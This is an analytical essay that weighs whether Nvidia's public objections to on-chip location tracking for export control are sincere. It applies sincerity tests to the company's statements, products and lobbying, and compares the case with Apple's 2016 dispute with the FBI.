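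People can also come to believe what suits them. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of the evidence, the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion adopt it only if they can build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. However, they search their memories selectively and examine unwelcome evidence more harshly, usually without noticing. In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article that linked caffeine to a disease in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but men's views did not depend on their consumption.

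A chip executive could remember every failed government backdoor, demand unusually strong proof that a location check is safe, and sincerely conclude that the check is dangerous. Outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from deliberate deception. A company's record can therefore be evidence that its stated reason is not the main one, but rarely proof that anyone lied.

### Why motive matters when only the company knows its chips

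Anyone who understands digital signatures can assess the argument by Nvidia's David Reber that a kill switch is a single point of failure. Outsiders have much more trouble checking a chipmaker's claim that a location function would take years to build or would expose other parts of a chip, because the internal designs and much of the firmware are secret. Without seeing those designs, Petrie had to estimate how long licensed operation would take to build. Congress depends partly on the company's word on such questions, and that word is weak evidence if the company would have said the same thing had it been false.

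Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a location check is infeasible. A disinterested engineer would call it infeasible 90 per cent of the time if it was, and 10 per cent of the time if it was not. Hearing this from the engineer should raise the lawmaker's estimate to 90 per cent. A chipmaker that fears losing sales might also say so 90 per cent of the time if the check was infeasible, but 60 per cent of the time if it was feasible. Hearing it from the chipmaker should raise the estimate only to:

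0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60 per cent

An admission that the check is feasible would be more informative. On the same invented figures, the chipmaker would admit this 40 per cent of the time if the check was feasible and 10 per cent of the time if it was not, so an admission should raise the lawmaker's estimate that the check is feasible from 50 to 80 per cent. Foster's account of his private conversations with Nvidia therefore matters, if it is accurate.

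Nvidia has commercial reasons both to resist location tracking and to support it. It earns roughly the same from a chip whether the buyer keeps it in Malaysia or sends it to China, so effective tracking could reduce its sales. But diversion also exposes the company to penalties and tighter export rules, and reliable tracking might persuade the US government to allow more exports. Outsiders would have to guess less about Nvidia's motives if it let independent researchers attack Fleet Intelligence and publish the results.

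### Five tests of sincerity

The public record allows five tests:

1. **Consistency with other products.** A company that considers a feature dangerous should not sell something equivalent under another name.
2. **Agreement between public and private statements.** A company that believes a check is impossible should say so to everyone, including lawmakers who understand the technology.
3. **Precision about the fault.** A company with a real technical worry can usually say which part of the design causes it and what an attacker could do.
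4. **A safer alternative.** A company that shares the aim of stopping smuggling has reason to propose a less risky method, even if that method costs it something.
5. **Response to evidence.** A sincere position should change when new facts emerge, and not merely because it has become costly to hold.

An honest company can fail any of these tests because its departments don't talk to each other, its lawyers advise it to say little, or its trade association publishes a compromise that no member would have written. The table lists the events to which the tests apply.

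| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Jensen Huang says there is no evidence of AI chip diversion, and lawmakers introduce the Chip Security Act |
| 5 August 2025 | Nvidia publishes Reber's post against backdoors and kill switches |
| December 2025 | The press reports that Nvidia has built optional location software |
| 3 March 2026 | The Semiconductor Industry Association calls on-chip mechanisms "potentially infeasible" |
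| October 2026 | Nvidia declines to say directly whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling |
| 12 November 2026 | MIT Technology Review publishes Foster's account, and Huang resigns as chief executive |
| 23 November 2026 | Nvidia reinstates Huang |
| 30 November 2026 | Nvidia requires some foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence |
| 3 December 2026 | Huang tells a Senate committee that Nvidia's chips have been smuggled into China |

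### Nvidia's own restrictions on its chips

#### The mining limiter

In February 2021 Nvidia released a gaming processor, the RTX 3060, that detected the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved its speed at them. Miners had been buying up gaming processors, and Nvidia said it wanted more of them to reach gamers. It also introduced a separate line of processors for miners. The restriction relied on a check between the chip, its firmware and its driver, the software a computer uses to control the chip. Nvidia said owners could not remove the restriction, but within weeks the company accidentally released a test driver that disabled it on some machines.

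Nvidia had therefore restricted a lawful use of its own product with a limiter that owners were not supposed to be able to remove. That is hard to reconcile with a general principle that users must control what their chips do. But Nvidia announced the limiter before the processor went on sale, so buyers could choose another product. The limiter also slowed only one kind of work and accepted no remote commands, so nobody could have used it to shut down a data centre.

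Nvidia's later experience with the limiter gives it a good reason to fear such controls. In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole data from the company and demanded that it remove the limiter. The leaked files included two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign software, which criminals then used to make malware look like Nvidia's. Nvidia's security staff could sincerely have concluded that a restriction attracts attackers and that even a large chipmaker can lose its signing credentials.

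#### Licensed software

Nvidia also sells software that lets several virtual machines share one data-centre processor. Each virtual machine borrows a licence from a server for a limited period and has to renew it. If it cannot get a licence, the software reduces its performance. Licensed operation has a similar structure.

The innocent explanation is that Nvidia's licence covers optional software, so an owner who dislikes the terms can run the chip without it. Customers can also host the licence server on their own premises, so an attack on Nvidia's servers need not affect them. A government licence for the whole chip would offer neither protection unless lawmakers required it. Nvidia's licensing business undermines the claim that expiring permissions are inherently unacceptable, but the company can still consistently oppose a remote command that one outside body controls.

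#### Disclosed software and a hardware mandate

Fleet Intelligence is a closer test because it can verify location. A company that thought every location function was an unacceptable security risk would not have deployed one on more than 100,000 processors or required some customers to use it.

Nvidia could reply that disclosed, read-only software differs from a hardware mandate because, if customers or researchers found a serious problem in the mandated hardware, the company could not withdraw it or easily repair it. On this reading, Nvidia has been consistent since Reber's post, which supported open software used with the customer's knowledge and consent.

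This defence was more persuasive when Congress first considered the Chip Security Act than it is now. The original wording could reasonably suggest new hardware, but the July 2025 redraft ruled out that reading. After that, a company mainly worried about hardware could have supported the new wording or asked for stronger safeguards in it. Nvidia's new requirement also weakens the point about consent, because a foreign neocloud that needs Nvidia's chips may have little choice but to accept the software.

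### What Nvidia reportedly said in private

Foster told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, they answered, "yeah, of course we can do this." He added that the company never put anything in writing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

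Foster has designed computer chips, so he is less likely than most lawmakers to have misunderstood a technical answer. But he co-sponsors the bill and is planning a stricter one, so the story helps his own cause. He also told it just as the scandal around Huang was building, and Infobae reports that he thought the scandal had increased his colleagues' support for tracking. He said he had never asked Nvidia why it did not adopt tracking voluntarily, a question that might have revealed its real objection.

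Former congressional staffers gave an account that conflicts with Foster's, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which relays a Semafor report. They recalled Nvidia telling them in 2025 that it could not meet the bill's location requirement. They said the company claimed that tracking would require entirely new technology and would still be easy to fool, and that its lobbyists warned of new cyber vulnerabilities. One former staffer accused Nvidia of lying to Congress while it was building the feature. These sources are unnamed and the report is second-hand, so their account carries less weight than Foster's on-the-record statement.

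If both accounts are accurate, Nvidia may have told a physicist one thing and less technical staff another. Some of the former staffers suspected this, saying the company counted on most congressional aides lacking the background to push back. But Nvidia's position may have changed. Foster, as reported, did not say when his conversations took place. If they came after Nvidia had built its software, the company could still have believed earlier that the task was impossible. The lobbyists may also not have known what the engineers were developing, or the two groups may have been answering different questions, since a chip that reports its location to a willing customer is much easier to build than one that a smuggler cannot fool.

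That innocent explanation can cover only a short period. TRT World reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had been demonstrating the software privately in the preceding months, so at least some employees knew during 2025 that a basic version worked. Dated notes of the meetings with Foster and the staffers would show whether Nvidia gave contradictory answers at the same time.

#### How far the trade association spoke for Nvidia

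The Semiconductor Industry Association questioned feasibility about three months after those reports. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, has sat on the association's board since 2018, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. A former official of the association told CBS that people became frustrated because the association "would just be echoing what Nvidia was saying". The former official also said Nvidia had overruled conciliatory wording, such as an acknowledgement of the government's national security concerns.

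This is one unnamed person's account, and the association did not respond to CBS. An Nvidia spokesperson described Teter as forthright and respectful on issues critical to the company. The report does not show that he wrote or approved the March statement. The association also had to consider manufacturers without a tool like Fleet Intelligence. For them, "untested" and "potentially infeasible" may have been fair descriptions.

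Even so, Nvidia had the means to correct the impression that its own chips could not support tracking. CBS reports that the company's lobbying spending grew from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and its team from four lobbyists to 34. The growth shows how much Nvidia cared about the outcome, but honest companies also spend more on lobbying when new rules threaten their sales.

### Which feature Nvidia objects to

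Reber's post explains precisely what makes a kill switch dangerous. Nvidia has been much less specific about location checks, which the post never mentions, and has not publicly identified a flaw in delay-based verification.

Many readers nevertheless took the post as an argument against tracking. Freedom Bunker notes that Reuters reported it as Nvidia urging Washington against location verification, and Taipei Times (2025) set it beside American proposals for location technology. If Nvidia did not intend that reading, it could have said so in one sentence. The ambiguity helped the company because it let arguments against remote disabling, the most dangerous feature, count against location verification, which is much milder.

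The wording of Nvidia's August 2025 post has a good innocent explanation. The Taipei Times reports that Nvidia published the post in English and Chinese a week after Beijing summoned the company over alleged backdoors. Chinese regulators had complained about both tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia needed to reassure customers in China quickly, and a careful comparison of the two features might have sounded evasive. This does not explain why the company had still not set out a specific objection to location checks more than a year later.

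Outsiders with no stake in the dispute blur the same distinctions, so careless wording is not always strategic. A subheading in TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* calls the November requirement mandatory "hardware installation", although Fleet Intelligence is software.

### Whether Nvidia offered a safer alternative

Nvidia described Fleet Intelligence, its read-only tool, mainly as a way for data-centre operators to monitor the "health, integrity and inventory" of their chips, as TRT World reported. It could instead have presented the tool to Congress in December 2025 as an alternative to the bill, offered to make it available for inspections, and asked lawmakers to wait for the results. When MIT Technology Review asked in October 2026 whether the tool could help prevent smuggling, Nvidia did not answer directly. It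 replied that known diversion was "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's own computing capacity, according to Bot Mutiny.

Nvidia may have had a sensible reason to say so little. Presenting the software as an enforcement tool would have given Chinese regulators more reason to accuse the company of tracking customers for Washington. Such commercial caution is not dishonest, but it left Congress without information that only Nvidia could supply and that was directly relevant to whether the bill was feasible.

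Nvidia also resisted paperwork checks on customers. In January 2026, American officials were drafting conditions for H200 exports to China, one of which would have made chip sellers identify their cloud customers before shipping. Freedom Bunker, again relaying Semafor, says Teter called this a deal-killer. Nvidia also reportedly wanted checks to begin only for buyers of tens of thousands of chips, while officials had proposed a few thousand. A seller may have practical objections to identifying future cloud customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security says companies routinely discuss licence conditions. Still, a company worried only about hardware security would have had less reason to oppose a paperwork check.

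Nvidia consulted its customers about the same conditions. Alibaba and ByteDance suggested changes, and Teter passed the Chinese companies' position on to American agencies at the request of the responsible Commerce official. This account comes from a House committee's summary of his testimony, reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). It is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of the changes. The episode confirms that customers' wishes influenced Nvidia's position on export conditions, but Commerce evidently did not regard that as improper.

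On-site checks are another alternative, and they add nothing to a chip. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, said after Teter's closed-door interview on 2 December that the lawyer was not aware of Nvidia verifying any H200s after shipping them to China, according to The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*. The Korea Times reports that Teter told lawmakers he was not in charge of compliance, so Nvidia may have made checks he did not know about. If it made none, it had not used a method that avoids every security objection it had raised. Nvidia promised on 30 November to check customers' sites after delivery, which would begin to address this.

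### Whether Nvidia responded to evidence or pressure

#### Three statements about smuggling

Huang told reporters in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. Some evidence was already public. Transformer points to Shenzhen vendors who openly sold restricted Nvidia chips, in a market The New York Times had described in 2024, and to three men whom Singapore prosecutors had charged with fraud in February 2025 in a suspected smuggling case.

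Huang has since testified that he learned of a federal investigation into Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, "sometime in 2024", according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’*. An investigation does not prove that a company diverted chips, and Huang might reasonably have said in 2025 that Nvidia had found no proof, but his statement was much broader than that.

By October 2026 Nvidia was calling the diversion insignificant instead of denying it. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports that he also said he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers do not send chips to China. The two statements are compatible because he blamed buyers further down the supply chain.

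#### The dispute over Megaspeed

Nvidia took at least one important step before the scandal by ending sales to Megaspeed. Huang testified that Nvidia had got the impression Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". According to Freedom Bunker, Nvidia says the sales ended in June 2025, more than a year before Huang resigned. On that account, Nvidia gave up a large customer because of what its own inspectors had found, as a company responding to evidence would do.

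The cut-off may not have worked. Freedom Bunker relays a Bloomberg report that Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 Nvidia processors in November 2025. Bloomberg also reported that the Megaspeed sales figure Nvidia gave the US government was about 50,000 chips too low. Neither figure proves that anyone sent the chips to China or that Nvidia knew where they had gone. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, Huang says Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating.

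If the trade records are accurate, they suggest that refusing to sell to a suspect company does not stop it from obtaining chips through others. Huang told senators that diversion happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". He was explaining why Nvidia could not see the diversion, but his argument also supports location checks, which can find a running chip without tracing every sale. However, he said chips often stay in boxes for weeks or months before installation, and location checks cannot find them during that time.

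#### The measures of November 2026

Nvidia announced its new measures three days before Huang's Senate hearing and two weeks after the Commerce Department tightened its rules for Southeast Asia. CBS News reports that the measures include compulsory Fleet Intelligence and new posts for a chief compliance officer and a vice president for national security risks. Nvidia also backed legislation that would explicitly authorize the new rules on remote access.

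In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the committee that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". About two months earlier, the company had declined to tell a magazine whether the tool could do this. No technical discovery in between is publicly known, but in that time Huang had resigned over reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, the Democrats had won Congress, and the Chip Security Act had regained momentum. Pressure is therefore the most likely explanation for the timing.

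It does not explain why Nvidia built the software, which it was demonstrating about a year before the crisis. Nvidia might also say that new reporting about Megaspeed was evidence that its earlier safeguards were too weak, and that running the tool on many more chips had made it more confident in the tool. These explanations are plausible, but they would be more convincing if Nvidia had published test results or announced a timetable before November.

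Huang's statement does not mention the Chip Security Act. He wrote that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply. He also said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. That is a claim about the company's beliefs, so outsiders can check it only against internal records.

In her opening statement, Senator Warren accused Huang of lying repeatedly to justify his sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The public record shows that his May 2025 statement was wrong, but to prove it was a lie, investigators would have to show that he knew it was false when he made it.

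### Apple's dispute with the FBI

Apple faced a similar accusation in 2016, when it refused to write software that would let the FBI unlock a gunman's iPhone. The Justice Department told the court that Apple's refusal seemed to rest on concern for "its business model and public brand marketing strategy". Apple did have a commercial interest, since it advertised its phones' privacy. But it also had a serious principled objection, supported by many independent security researchers, that the same software could have weakened the protection of other iPhones.

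Apple treated whether it could build the software the FBI wanted as a separate question from whether it thought it should. It told the court that six to ten employees could probably build it in two to four weeks. It identified the protections the FBI wanted removed, including the limit on wrong passcode guesses. It had also given the FBI data from the phone's online backups. The judge and the public could therefore assess Apple's objection without having to trust the company about feasibility.

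In 2018 Apple moved Chinese customers' online accounts to a company owned by a provincial government and stored the encryption keys in China. It said Chinese law required this if it wanted to keep offering the service there. Apple's commitment to privacy had limits when a large market was at stake, but that does not show its argument against the FBI was insincere.

The government's motives were mixed too. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had not consulted all its technical staff before going to court. One senior official suspected that a colleague preferred a ruling against Apple to a technical solution. Even if that suspicion was right, the FBI had a legitimate reason to want the phone's contents.

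Nvidia could have taken Apple's approach and told Congress that it could locate its newer chips but opposed a legal requirement because of the effect on foreign customers. Lawmakers might have rejected that argument, but they would have known that the dispute was about policy rather than physics or engineering.

### The same tests for supporters of tracking

Some supporters of tracking also stand to make money, including the six specialist firms that wrote to Congress in June 2026 in favour of the Chip Security Act. Rejecting their letter for that reason would be the genetic fallacy again, but Congress should not treat the letter as independent evidence that verification works or increases sales.

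GeoComply passes the consistency test in one respect, because it already sells the kind of service it recommends. But a well-funded smuggler who controls 10,000 chips is a different attacker from a gambler pretending to be in New Jersey. The company could show that its confidence is also justified for chips by letting outsiders try to defeat its method on real data-centre processors.

Advocacy groups have no chips or tracking services to sell, but they may overstate the case for a policy they have campaigned for. The CAIS Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but under the clause it quotes, the bill merely does not require them. The group is as imprecise here as Nvidia was about tracking, and in both cases the imprecision favours the speaker's own side. It may also have been innocently simplifying a legal clause for the public.

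Funding can connect people who look independent. Transformer quotes James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, who says the key needed for location checks is already inside Nvidia's processors. Transformer discloses that the institute gives money to Transformer's publisher. Petrie cites Nvidia's documentation, so readers can check his claim whatever his motives.

Supporters' cost estimates are hard to reconcile. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million over several years. According to Transformer, the same institute has estimated 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, which comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The larger figure may assume a much wider network, and using existing cloud servers might reduce it. Either amount is small compared with the value of the chips,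 but supporters who call the system cheap should say which version they mean.

The alternatives that the six tracking firms would accept could be the clearest sign of their priorities. The Commerce Department might decide that audits and Nvidia's own software are enough, and the firms could then earn little or nothing from the law. A firm that mainly wanted to stop smuggling would still support the bill on those terms, while one that mainly wanted a new market would push for rules requiring an outside supplier.
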